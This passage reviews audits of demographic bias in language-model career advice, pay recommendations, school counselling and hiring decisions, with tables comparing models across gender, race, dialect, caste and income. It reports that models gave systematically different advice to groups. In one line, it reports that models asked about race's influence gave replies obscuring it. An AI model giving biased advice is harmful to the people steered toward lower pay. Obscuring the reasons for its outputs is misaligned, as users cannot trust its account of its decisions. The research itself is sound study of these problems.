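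*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) measured which occupations twelve model versions, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated with the writers of tweets in African American Vernacular English or standard American English. Some of the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, one in each dialect, and the prompts never mentioned race.

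Each of 84 occupations received a score that was positive if the models linked it more to the African American dialect and negative if they linked it more to standard English. The average was slightly but reliably negative, so the models were less likely to associate speakers of the dialect with any job. The occupations with the weakest links to the dialect included psychologist, professor and economist. Those with the strongest included cook, soldier, guard, singer, musician and comedian. In a regression across 65 occupations, a stronger link to the dialect predicted lower prestige and accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige. The relationship had the same direction in every model but was weaker in GPT-3.5, which linked the dialect especially strongly to entertainment.

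Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models were simply penalising informal or unusual English. They tried other dialects, including Appalachian English, and text full of errors, but neither adequately explained the result. Their task was still very different from career advice, because a tweet about bad dreams contains almost no information about someone's abilities, whereas a user asking about work would normally mention some.

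Newer models still penalise African American Vernacular English, at least in related tasks. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that all 19 models it tested rated writers of the dialect as less hireable, 14 significantly so. The models also rated these writers as less educated, an effect that was more than twice as large and significant in every model. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that ten models associated both this dialect and a Nigerian vernacular with more negative adjectives related to housing. Neither study repeated the test of job prestige, so it is a reasonable guess, but not an established result, that current models still link the dialect to lower-status occupations.

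### Why the occupation can matter more than the salary

Within one occupation, the pay a model recommends usually differs between demographic groups by a few percent. Pay differences between occupations can be several times larger, so a biased job suggestion could cost a worker much more than a biased salary recommendation.

When ChatGPT suggested jobs for the laid-off friend, the median salary was $30,000 for Mexican men, while a typical median in that audit was $89,000. For comparison, the median earnings of men and women in the same occupation differed by an average of 13% across 16 occupations, according to Nghiem and colleagues' tabulation of the Census Bureau's 2022 American Community Survey. The models' salary recommendations for candidates with identical biographies differed between groups by at most about 5%.

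| Source of the difference | Per year | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Different occupation ($89,000 or $30,000) | $59,000 | $2,360,000 |
| Official gender gap within an occupation (13% of $89,000) | $11,600 | $464,000 |
| Largest gap in the models' advice (5% of $89,000) | $4,450 | $178,000 |

(The 40-year totals ignore raises, inflation and job changes. The two salaries come from ChatGPT, but GPT-3.5's pay figures followed official medians closely across occupations, with an average error of 16% to 18%.)

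Most biased suggestions are a matter of degree, so it is also useful to calculate how large a shift would match a 5% pay gap. If a model suggests only these two jobs, each percentage point by which it favours one group for the better-paid job widens the gap in average suggested pay by $590 a year. A shift of about 7.5 points would therefore produce the $4,450 gap. ChatGPT's gender gap in driving and warehouse suggestions was over 20 points, but the median pay of its suggestions was similar for men and women because both mostly got suggestions of comparable value.

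The comparison assumes that people take the jobs a model suggests, which is a much stronger assumption than that they ask for the salary it suggests. A laid-off cook can immediately ask for $2,000 less but can't become a software engineer without training, and a software engineer is unlikely to become a cook just because a model suggests it. Career advice can probably change someone's earnings most while they are still deciding what to study.

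### Advice to schools about students

Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek v3.2. They told each model to act as a school counsellor with 15 years of experience, described a student, and asked multiple-choice questions, scoring the answers from 1 to 4. Each student had one of 14 labels for race and gender, family income or immigrant background, except in the control, where the label was just "a student". The descriptions ranged from the label alone to the label plus grades, attendance and activities. The study covered ten kinds of school decision, with ten vignettes and three questions each, and collected 243,000 answers.

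About 15% of the main comparisons with the control remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The largest differences tended to appear when the model received only the label:

| Student | Decision | Difference from "a student" |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income | Graduation planning | −0.59 |
| Affluent | Graduation planning | +0.39 |
| Low-income | College counselling | −0.42 |
| Affluent | College counselling | +0.47 |
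| Asian girl | College counselling | +0.36 |
| African American girl | College counselling | +0.37 |
| Immigrant | Gifted programme | −0.34 |

In graduation planning, scores for low-income and affluent students differed by almost a full point on a scale only three points long. The three questions behind that result cover the student's potential, likely success, and likely future, from service work to a professional career, but not what the student should do. A model could predict worse outcomes for poorer students because they face more obstacles, and still give them the same advice. The college counselling result is better evidence of different advice because one of its questions is whether to recommend the workforce or a good university, though the score also includes potential and future prospects.

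Adamczyk and colleagues compared these patterns with published research on human teachers, who tend to expect less of poorer students and more of Asian students in mathematics, even when performance is equal. The models showed the same pattern. But research also finds that teachers underestimate African American students, while the models rated them above the control in college counselling. When the description was vague and negative, the models rated nearly every labelled group above the control, and African American boys scored 0.56 points higher for gifted programmes. Adamczyk and colleagues suspect that training overcorrected for bias, but they didn't test this.

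These figures are harder to compare with research on teachers because they compare Black students with students of no stated race, whereas that research typically compares Black students with White students. Stating any race might raise a rating somewhat. African American and Asian girls had almost identical advantages in college counselling, which would fit that explanation.

The gaps shrank considerably when the models had more information about the student. For labels related to income and class, the average gap fell from 0.31 points with the label alone to 0.08 when average grades and attendance were added. The models apparently relied on the label mainly when they had little other information, as ChatGPT may have done with the Mexican friend. DeepSeek Reasoner, however, kept its biases when it received concrete data. The models also differed widely. Grok had the largest gaps between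 rich and poor students, while GPT-5.2 showed no significant difference for 13 of the 14 labels.

### Advice to students about universities

When a student asks a chatbot directly, the reply may determine which universities the student considers. In *Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), simulated students asked three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, for three master's programmes where they had a good chance of acceptance. The 360 student profiles varied by gender (male, female or transgender), economic class and nationality (40 in total), and each model answered each prompt ten times.

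Between 52% and 80% of the recommendations were for universities in the United States and Britain. The models tended to suggest engineering and computer science to men, social science and development studies to women, and gender studies and social work to transgender students. The basic prompt didn't mention a field, so these were again guesses. But when Shailya and colleagues added a strong academic record in engineering, women and transgender students still received many suggestions in social policy. That is harder to defend, because the prompt now indicated a suitable field and the suggestions only partly reflected it.

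Mistral and Llama suggested less prestigious universities to students from a "low-class" financial background than to those from a "high-class" one. Shailya and colleagues converted world rankings into a score from 0 to 1, with 0 for any university outside the top 1,200. Mistral's average fell from 0.96 for "high-class" students to 0.57 for "low-class" students. Universities ranked about 44th and 513th would receive those scores. Llama's average fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.79.

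Whether this is bias depends on what the student wanted. Someone who mentions having little money may want affordable universities, and a good adviser would take that into account. But the prompt was about the chance of acceptance, which for many programmes doesn't depend on income, and a student who never hears about a leading university can't look for its scholarships. A better reply would probably include both affordable and leading universities and explain the cost of each.

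In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) examined the same ambiguity for race. They asked seven chatbot models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to recommend American universities and neighbourhoods. Some users stated their race, while others only mentioned something associated with it or wrote in a dialect. The researchers then looked up how many people of the user's race attended each university or lived in each neighbourhood.

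When users stated a race other than White, the models suggested places with a larger share of people of that race. This could be useful personalisation, since a Black student might want to hear about historically Black universities. But the suggestions also shifted, by a smaller amount, when a user merely mentioned something like volunteering for an organisation that serves Black communities. Dialect had little effect on which places the models suggested, but it affected how they described universities. The models emphasised part-time work more to Black students and lenient admissions more to Hispanic students, although all the students had expressed the same concern about cost.

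There is less evidence on the choice of subject. *Dissecting Bias of ChatGPT in College Major Recommendations* (2023) found that an early ChatGPT suggested substantially different majors depending on the student's profile. *Bias-Aware AI Chatbot for Engineering Advising at the University of Maryland* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which ChatGPT recommended science and engineering majors more often to Hispanic and Asian students than to Black or White students with identical records. In that study, Claude recommended colleges with lower test scores and lower salaries to Black students. All of these models have since been replaced, and some newer ones might do better, since GPT-5.2 showed small gaps in the counselling audit.

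Asking a chatbot about such differences is not a reliable way to detect them. When Kantharuban and colleagues later asked the models whether the user's race had influenced the recommendations, the replies tended to obscure its effect.

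## Audits of recommended pay

Career advice about a particular job often includes a recommended salary, so auditors can measure any gap between groups in dollars. Audits that signal gender with a statement, a pronoun or a name have usually found that models recommend higher pay for men. The gap is often about 1% of the salary, although in the largest study of recent American models, one model's gap was ten times another's. There is less evidence on other groups, such as castes or religions, and it is harder to interpret.

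### Salary targets for men and women

Born and colleagues published the most detailed audit of negotiation advice in October 2026, using 86,000 queries across two studies. To make Study 1 resemble real use, they based its prompts on how experienced professionals had used an AI negotiation coach in executive courses at two US universities. The user was a man or a woman, aged 35 or 45, and a marketing manager, an information systems manager or a management consultant. They ran 500 queries for each of the twelve combinations. The prompts deliberately gave little other information, which left the model a lot of room to fill in details.

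Recommended pay was higher for men in all six combinations of age and occupation. The average gap was $2,408 (95% confidence interval $2,097 to $2,720).

Study 2 signalled gender with first names and matching pronouns instead of stating it. Its hypotheses were registered before the data were collected. Each of four models received 20,000 queries, and all four recommended higher salaries to men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594. The pooled gap was $5,820.

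The pooled figure depends heavily on Claude. Each model received the same number of queries, so the pooled figure should be roughly the plain average of the four gaps, which would then add up to about $23,280. Claude accounts for 68% of this. The other three models average about $2,455, very close to the result of Study 1. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash must each have a gap between $1,594 and about $4,200. Born and colleagues put more weight on the gaps' shared direction than on the pooled figure, which seems right because adding or dropping one model could change the average by thousands of dollars.

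If the target were $200,000, the gap would be 0.8% for Llama and 8% for Claude. Cohen's d, the gap divided by the standard deviation of the answers, ranged from 0.14 to 0.56. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man's recommendation is higher than a randomly chosen woman's about 54% of the time at a d of 0.14 and about 65% of the time at 0.56. Even with the largest effect, a woman who compared one answer with a male colleague's would have about a one in three chance of finding hers higher.

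The models also suggested a range to negotiate within, and all four gave men a wider one. Claude's ranges were $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 for women. If the target sits in the middle of the range, the top was about $19,400 higher for a man and the bottom about $12,500 higher, so the gap would be largest for the most ambitious negotiators. (Part of the extra width may simply come with the higher targets.)

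### What else to ask for

Born and colleagues argue that bias could be harder to notice in the other terms of a job offer than in salary. Many employers have formal pay scales or publish pay ranges, whereas remote work or a client-facing role is usually arranged privately.

The 6,000 replies in Study 1 contained 139,151 suggested terms, or about 23 each. Standard items such as health and retirement benefits came up about equally often for men and women, but less standard ones did not. Advice to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of those of parental leave, while 89% of the mentions of client engagement and 61% of those of stock options or other equity were in advice to men. These percentages are shares of each term's mentions, so a high percentage doesn't mean that models suggested the term often.

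Study 2 removed that problem by giving every model the same 25 terms to rank. The results are odds ratios, which are above 1 for terms that tended to rank higher for women and below 1 for terms that tended to rank higher for men.

| Term | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
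| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 |

If a term has an even chance of landing in the top half of a man's list, a ratio of 2.32 means it has about a 70% chance of landing in the top half of a woman's list, and a ratio of 0.61 means it has about a 38% chance. The models also ranked salary increases lower for women, so a woman who followed the advice would ask for less money and push less hard for it.

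Ten terms ranked significantly higher for women and fourteen for men, leaving only wellness programmes with no significant difference. The large ratios at the two ends of the list are better evidence than this count, because if remote work moves up for women, something else has to move down, and with 80,000 queries, even very small shifts can be significant. The large ratios also matter more in practice, because people can usually press only a few points in a negotiation and tend to drop whatever is at the bottom of the list.

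Born and colleagues tested whether the differences follow a stereotype or are arbitrary. They asked 500 American adults to rate each of the 25 terms from −10 (strongly associated with a traditional breadwinner) to +10 (strongly associated with a traditional caregiver). They then compared these ratings with how much more importance the models gave each term for men than for women. The more people associated a term with caregiving, the less the models tended to prioritise it for men relative to women (rank correlation −0.71, 95% interval −0.86 to −0.45). The estimate is imprecise because there were only 25 terms, but the pattern appeared in all four models.

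One objection is that if women on average care more about flexible hours, an adviser who knows nothing else about a woman might reasonably mention them first. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who has expressed no preference is statistical discrimination even if the average is correct. They also cite research in which men's and women's stated preferences for family-friendly terms became more alike once people saw what those terms would cost them over a career. The objection has some force for the ranking, where every item is reasonable to want, but much less for the salary target, since few people of either gender would prefer less money for the same job.

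The audit has other limits. It covers only American professional jobs, in English. The names in Study 2 are all stereotypically White, so the audit can't show whether the gap differs for Black or Hispanic women. The fixed list of 25 terms makes answers comparable but prevents a model from suggesting anything else. The link between a term and a gender role may also differ in other countries. Where the law guarantees long parental leave, for example, workers have less reason to negotiate for it.

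### Pay advice in India

Nair and colleagues released *RupeeBias*, a much broader audit, in September 2026. It has 39,150 prompts about work in the Indian technology sector, in English and in Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use online. The user states one fact about their identity, from 87 options: 24 castes, 12 religions, 30 regional identities, 5 genders, 11 categories of disability and 5 kinds of settlement, from large city to village.

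The prompts cover four kinds of question. A new computer science graduate with a stated university and grade average asks what salary to expect. An engineer asks what percentage raise to expect after a strong, average or weak year. Another engineer asks how to counter an offer at 70%, 100% or 130% of the market rate. A freelancer asks what to charge for a website, an app or search optimisation. In half of the freelance prompts, the stated identity is the customer's.

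Across nine models, two prompts that differed only in identity produced answers 20.2% apart on average. The table shows this relative pair gap for each model, the share of English pairs more than 10% apart, and the consistency of the ranking of groups in English (Kendall's W).

| Model | Average gap | Pairs above 10% | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1% | 25% | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.8% | 19% | 0.27 |
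| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 32% | 0.27 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.5% | 27% | 0.21 |
| GLM 5.1 | 18.5% | 43% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 52% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.5% | 64% | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.7% | 49% | 0.11 |
| Sarvam 105B | 37.9% | 78% | 0.12 |

Sarvam 105B, the one model developed in India, had the largest gaps. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the fewest pairs above 10%, but its English gap still averaged 14.3%. Haiku's answers usually changed little, but the pairs above 10% must have been at least 32% apart on average to produce that figure.

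These gaps are far larger than those in the American audits, but there are good reasons not to read them as a 20% pay penalty for anyone.

More than a third of the prompts call for a percentage raise rather than a salary, and most models had their largest gaps on these questions. If a model suggests a 10% raise to one engineer and 12% to another with the same current salary, the relative gap between the raises is 18%, but the new salaries would differ by only 1.8%.

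The gaps are also similar across identities. Averaged over the nine models, the English results show a gap of 19.3% for caste, about 20% for each of gender, religion and region, 20.7% for disability, and 22.0% for urban or rural location. If the gaps came mainly from what models associate with particular groups, the caste and gender gaps would probably differ more. A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that changing almost any phrase at the start of the prompt changes the answer.

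The consistency scores fit that explanation. When there are many prompts, Kendall's W is close to the average correlation between the group rankings on any two of them. A score of 0.27 therefore means that the ranking on one prompt only weakly predicts the ranking on another. A stable order of groups accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in ranks for the most consistent models in English, and about a tenth for DeepSeek and Sarvam. The rest changes with the university, the employer or the phrasing of the question.

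Nair and colleagues worded each question in two or three ways and checked whether the ranking of groups stayed the same. They recorded the lowest correlation between any two versions, which makes the test strict. In English the average was 0.32. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.6, while DeepSeek and Sarvam were near zero, so rewording a question could reorder the groups almost completely for those two models. The average for gender was only 0.14.

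The main results don't include a paraphrase baseline like the one Yang and colleagues used in medicine, so they don't show how much of the 20.2% is due to wording. The low consistency suggests that wording has a large effect.

Some differences have a consistent direction. Several models gave lower pay figures to a user who mentioned an intellectual disability than to an otherwise identical user who mentioned having no disability. Models also frequently told freelancers to charge a customer from a major city more than one from a village. This favours the village customer, but it would lower the income of a freelancer who works mostly for villagers. Rankings by disability and location also changed least when prompts were reworded.

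For caste, religion and gender, the direction of the gap depended much more on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to recommend higher figures to Jains and lower ones to Muslims, Christians and Sikhs, while Claude Opus 4.7 recommended almost equal figures across religions. Haiku also gave lower figures to women and non-binary people, but Kimi K2.5 gave its lowest figures to men. An Indian woman could therefore be given a lower or higher figure than a man, depending on which chatbot she uses.

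An unstable gap still leaves a user who gets a low figure worse off, whether or not others in the same group also get low figures. It would add random error to everyone's advice, whereas a stable gap would push one group's pay down over many conversations.

### Earlier audits

Geiger and colleagues audited four versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024 and found a small gender gap and much larger effects from almost everything else they tested. When the user was a graduate asking for advice, all four versions recommended higher salaries to users with he/him pronouns than to users with she/her pronouns, by roughly $1,000 on average, or about 1% of the salary. None of the versions showed a significant difference between "he" and "she" when the user was a hiring manager.

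For comparison, the oldest and newest versions' recommendations differed by at least $20,000 on average when the graduate asked. At the time, people without an account got an older version that recommended lower salaries, so access to the newer versions affected the recommendation far more than a user's pronouns did. Averaged over the four versions, a computer science degree raised the recommendation by about $6,000 compared with a prompt that mentioned no subject, and a history degree lowered it by about $12,600. Naming Harvard added about $7,100. Three of the versions also recommended more to graduates of Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter novels, than to graduates who didn't name a university.

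Rounding can also distort the gap between medians. In this audit, ChatGPT tended to answer in steps of $5,000. For GPT-4o, the median recommendation was $140,000 for "he" and $135,000 for "she", but the averages differed by only $809. For GPT-4 Turbo, the medians were identical and the averages differed by $1,324. The medians alone would suggest a substantial gap for GPT-4o and none for GPT-4 Turbo, even though the averages differed more for GPT-4 Turbo.

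Whether users stated pronouns at all also affected the advice. The largest gap in the pronoun tests, $3,936, was between users who stated they/them pronouns and users who stated none. This gap may be due as much to the extra sentence in the prompt as to gender.

Nghiem and colleagues asked models to act as a hiring manager and recommend a salary for a named candidate in 28 occupations. When the prompt included a biography with all signs of gender removed except the name, the average gap in recommended salary was 0.73% for GPT-3.5 and 1.17% for Llama 3, and the models recommended less for women in nearly every occupation with a significant gap. GPT-3.5 recommended less for White women than for White men in 19 of the 28 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 16. Race had a less uniform effect. Both models recommended more for Black men than for White men in 16 occupations, while their recommendations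 for Hispanic women were consistently the lowest or close to it.

Across 16 occupations with official pay data, the average gender gap in recommended pay was larger when prompts included a biography. It rose from 0.14% to 0.40% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.42% to 1.01% for Llama 3, counting all gaps whether or not they were significant. Some other results suggest that biographies shrink the gap, as they might by giving the model information beyond a name. Without biographies, Llama 3's average gap was 3.75% in the occupations with significant gaps, and its recommendations for surgeons ranged from 10% below the overall average for Black women to 13% above it for White men. But the tests without biographies used far fewer prompts, so only large gaps could reach significance and count toward that 3.75% average.

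Including a concrete number in the prompt seems to reduce differences in recommended pay between groups more than including a description does. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) used 40 names in 42 prompts about hiring, purchases, elections, chess and sport, and ran each combination 100 times. (This Salinas is not the one who led the laid-off-friend audit.) In the hiring prompts, an employer asks what initial salary to offer a security guard, a software developer or a lawyer. One version gives no details, another adds the candidate's age and three years of experience, and a third also gives the candidate's previous salary.

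Across the scenarios, names associated with women and Black people usually led to worse outcomes, and Black women's names had the worst of all. Descriptive details sometimes reduced the differences and sometimes increased them, but a relevant number removed most of them. The clearest illustration comes from a prompt about what to offer for a used bicycle. GPT-4's average suggested offer changed like this:

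| Information in the prompt | Seller with a White man's name | Seller with a Black woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| None | $226 | $61 |
| Make, model and year | $351 | $336 |
| The same, plus a $500 book value | $396 | $393 |

A job seeker could apply this by including a pay survey figure in the question. The previous salary is a riskier benchmark. If a woman was underpaid in her last job, a model that bases its recommendation on that salary will carry the gap into her next one, even if it ignores her gender. Including a figure doesn't always prevent gaps, either. Nair and colleagues' counter-offer prompts state the salary on offer, yet DeepSeek V3.2 had its largest gaps on them.

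*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, another audit that put models in the employer's role, found that most of the models it tested recommended lower pay for women than for men, with GPT-4 and Gemini as the exceptions. The gap across all industries combined was under 3 cents on the dollar.

### The $120,000 example

Sorokovikova and colleagues tested the salary advice that models give to workers, varying ethnicity and migrant status as well as gender. Four models each advised people applying for junior and senior jobs in five fields. Of 400 comparisons between two identities, such as Black and White or migrant and refugee, 111 showed a significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. Mixtral 8x22B had the most significant differences, with 34 in its 100 comparisons, and GPT-4o mini had the fewest, with 21. Recommended salaries tended to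 be lower for women, people of colour and Hispanic people, and were mostly lower for refugees than for other migrants.

They then combined the identities with the highest and lowest average recommendations into two people, a "male Asian expatriate" and a "female Hispanic refugee", and ran the experiment again. The man's recommended pay was significantly higher in 35 of 40 comparisons. Because they collected new answers, the result isn't just a product of selecting chance highs and lows from the first round. But these were the two most extreme combinations they could build, and most users will be somewhere in between. "Expatriate" and "refugee" also suggest different economic circumstances. An expatriate may well be a professional sent abroad by a company, while a refugee may have had to start again without recognised qualifications. A model could respond to those circumstances as well as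 to the person's origin.

One pair of answers from this research became well known through press coverage. TNW's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model suggested that a female applicant request $280,000 and that a male applicant with an otherwise identical prompt request $400,000. Ivan Yamshchikov, one of the researchers, told TNW that changing two letters in the prompt had changed the recommended salary by $120,000 a year.

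However, o3 isn't among the models listed in the paper, and the example is a single pair. It shows that a man and a woman could have received these two answers, but not how often that happens or whether gender was the cause. If o3 ignored gender and answered $280,000 or $400,000 at random with equal probability, one pair in four would look like this one, and one in four would show the reverse. A striking example may also be the most extreme of several attempts.

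The article also says that the models "consistently" advised women to ask for less, but nearly three quarters of the paper's comparisons showed no significant difference. With only 30 answers per prompt, though, the experiment would have missed many small gaps.

### Why the studies disagree

The table puts the main results side by side. "Worker" and "employer" indicate who asks the model for advice.

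| Study | Models | Cue | Who got more | Size, as a share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues, worker | Four versions of ChatGPT | Stated pronouns | Men | About 1% |
| Geiger and colleagues, employer | The same four | Pronouns | No significant difference between men and women | Near zero |
| Nghiem and colleagues, employer | GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B | Names | Men, in most occupations | 0.7% to 1.2%; up to 5% between groups defined by race and gender |
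| *What's in a Name?*, employer | GPT-4 and five others | Names | Usually men and White people | Near zero in most scenarios once the prompt includes a relevant number |
| *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, employer | Several older models | Names or pronouns | Men, except with GPT-4 and Gemini | Under 3% |
| Sorokovikova and colleagues, worker | Four models from 2024 and 2025 | Stated identity | Often men and expatriates | No overall figure; 28% of comparisons significant |
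| Born and colleagues, Study 2, worker | Four recent models | Names and pronouns | Men, with all four models | 0.8% to 8% on an assumed $200,000 |
| Nair and colleagues, worker | Nine recent models | Stated identity | Depends on the model | Answers 8% to 38% apart in either direction, but not all answers are salaries |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from how the studies measure pay gaps. The Indian figures are averages of absolute differences, which include the effect of wording, while the American studies mostly report averages of signed differences. A model could easily have a 20% gap by the first measure and a 1% gap by the second.

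Whether the worker or the employer asks also matters. The one study that tested the same question from both perspectives found a gender gap only when the worker asked. This pattern isn't universal, since the models that Nghiem and colleagues tested as employers recommended lower pay for women. But a worker is partly asking how hard to negotiate, and a stereotype could affect the model's judgement of that too.

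The audits by Kearney and colleagues and by Tonneau and colleagues showed that changing the cue can reverse the result. Every study in the table used a name, a pronoun or a direct statement. The finding that men get higher pay recommendations is fairly solid for users who reveal their gender by name or statement, but it may not hold for those who reveal it only through what they write about.

The amount of information in the prompt probably contributes too. In Study 1, Born and colleagues gave their models very little information, which is when stereotypes are likely to have the most influence. Real users often mention their experience, current pay or an offer. But the evidence from biographies is mixed, so a detailed question may still get a biased answer.

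None of this explains the tenfold difference between Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both received the same prompts with the same names, so the difference must come from the models themselves or the settings they ran with. Newer models do not always have smaller gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is much newer than the models in the 2024 audits, but its gap in dollars is larger than any average gender gap those audits reported. Claude models were not consistently worse than others, however. In the Indian audit, two other Claude models had some of the smallest gaps, while GPT-5.4-mini, whose gender gap in the American audit was at most about $4,200, had some of the largest.

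## Audits in which the model screens applicants

Many audits have the language model act as an employer and decide whom to interview. They don't measure advice to workers, but they test some of the same models with the same kinds of demographic cue, and they often find differences in the opposite direction. Several models that recommend lower pay to women also rate women slightly higher as applicants.

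### Yes-or-no decisions by fourteen models

Gao and colleagues modeled their audit closely on the résumé experiments on human employers. They took 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs at large US companies and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair differed only in name, with one distinctively White and the other distinctively Black. This produced 24,024 usable pairs per model, and another 48,048 pairs varied gender. They set the temperature to zero and switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 models. The models considered one applicant at a time.

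Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs, accepting only the White applicant in 953 and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs gave White names an advantage of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs, almost the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among human employers. The model also favoured men by 1.92 points. These gaps look small partly because GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applicants. It rejected about 10% of Black applicants and 8% of White ones, so a Black applicant was about a quarter more likely to be rejected.

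Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant racial gap. Two of the nine results would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. Most of the later models also favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap, at 5.80 points, and no other model exceeded 2.12. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap for race or gender.

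Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. However, GPT-3.5-turbo is their only model from 2023, so the audit provides little evidence about older models in general. The evidence on later models is much stronger because those models come from eight developers.

Even newer models may be closer to neutral. Vohra and Ravikiran included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 in their audit and found that shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by about 0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval that excludes a gap much larger than half a percentage point. When the models instead rated applicants from 1 to 5, Black names scored 0.047 points higher, a difference that was not significant after correction.

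### Choosing between two candidates

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. He then repeated the question with the names swapped. The test covered 70 occupations and about 30,700 decisions. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 significantly favoured women.

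The models chose women 56.9% of the time, whereas a model that ignored the names would choose them half the time. This means the woman won both rounds in about 14 more pairs per hundred than the man did. The preference nearly disappeared when the models scored the same CVs separately from 1 to 10. Women's scores were only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no individual model showed a significant difference. When two candidates are almost equal and the model has to pick one, even a tiny preference can decide the result. The order of the CVs mattered more than gender, as the models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time.

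Language models wrote all the CVs, and the two in each pair were similarly strong. Close choices were therefore probably more common than in an ordinary pile of applications, though Rozado points out that finalists for a real job are often closely matched too.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built pairs of résumés in which the candidates were either equally qualified or differed by one to three relevant qualifications. When nine models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they selected White men least often, although GPT-5 selected all four groups at nearly the same rate. When one candidate was more qualified, the models overrated each group about equally often, so the demographic cue seems to have mattered mainly when qualifications were equal.

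Some models rarely choose between equally qualified applicants unless they have to. When allowed to choose neither of two equally qualified software engineers, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 99% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 18% of the time. An audit that forces a choice can therefore find a preference that would seldom affect a hiring tool that allows ties.

### Japanese résumés

Most of this evidence comes from English prompts and Western-style CVs. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether the preference for women also appears in Japan, where women hold only about 11% of managerial positions. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and paired each one with 12 male and 12 female names in turn. Five models, prompted in Japanese, scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs in finance and healthcare.

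Women scored 0.162 points higher than men on average. The preference for women was strongest in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, weaker in DeepSeek-V3, and not statistically significant in Llama 3.3 70B. It appeared for finance managers and doctors as well as for secretaries and nurses. Women also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, even though few women manage Japanese companies.

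Telling the model to ignore the candidate's name and gender didn't significantly reduce the overall gap. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of it, which was inevitable because the male and female prompts differed only in the name. This doesn't show that removing names would work on real résumés, which can reveal gender in other ways.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 converted the résumés and was also one of the five evaluators. That could have affected its overall scores but not the gender gap, because men and women had the same résumés.

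### Indian job advertisements

In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They used 332,044 advertisements from an Indian government job portal and asked six open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X". The prompt included no résumé and said the two were equally qualified.

Their abstract says that most of the models tended to favour men. The detailed results are more mixed:

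| Model | Chose the woman | Chose the woman, order reversed | Pay in jobs where it chose women, at equal callback rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 1.4% | 99.9% | 57% lower |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.6% | 13% lower |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 41.1% | 9% lower |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 79.6% | 9% lower |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 99.5% | 16% higher |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 99.2% | 48% lower |

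Three models favoured men and three favoured women. When the order of "Mr." and "Ms." was reversed, two favoured men and four favoured women. Ministral went from almost never choosing the woman to almost always choosing her, so its overall rate is very weak evidence of a gender preference. Llama 3.1 was the most stable and leaned moderately toward men.

The pay results in the last column are a better reason for concern. Each model assigns a probability to choosing the woman, and Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted the cut-off until every model chose women for half of the jobs. They then compared the advertised pay in the jobs where each model chose women with that in the jobs where it chose men. (The table converts their logarithmic differences to percentages.) Five of the six models chose women for lower-paid jobs. So a model could give men and women the same number of interviews and still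 direct women toward lower-paid jobs.

This result depends partly on the adjustment. In the original answers, women's jobs paid less than men's with three models, more with two, and about the same with one. Also, only 36% of the advertisements stated a salary range.

For Llama 3.1, the pay gap was about 3% and disappeared when Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi compared similar jobs within the same occupation and state. The gap therefore came from the kinds of jobs the model chose women for. Llama 3.1 was also more likely to choose the woman when an advertisement mentioned remote work or flexible schedules, and the man when it mentioned travel or night shifts. Born and colleagues found a similar division in negotiation advice.

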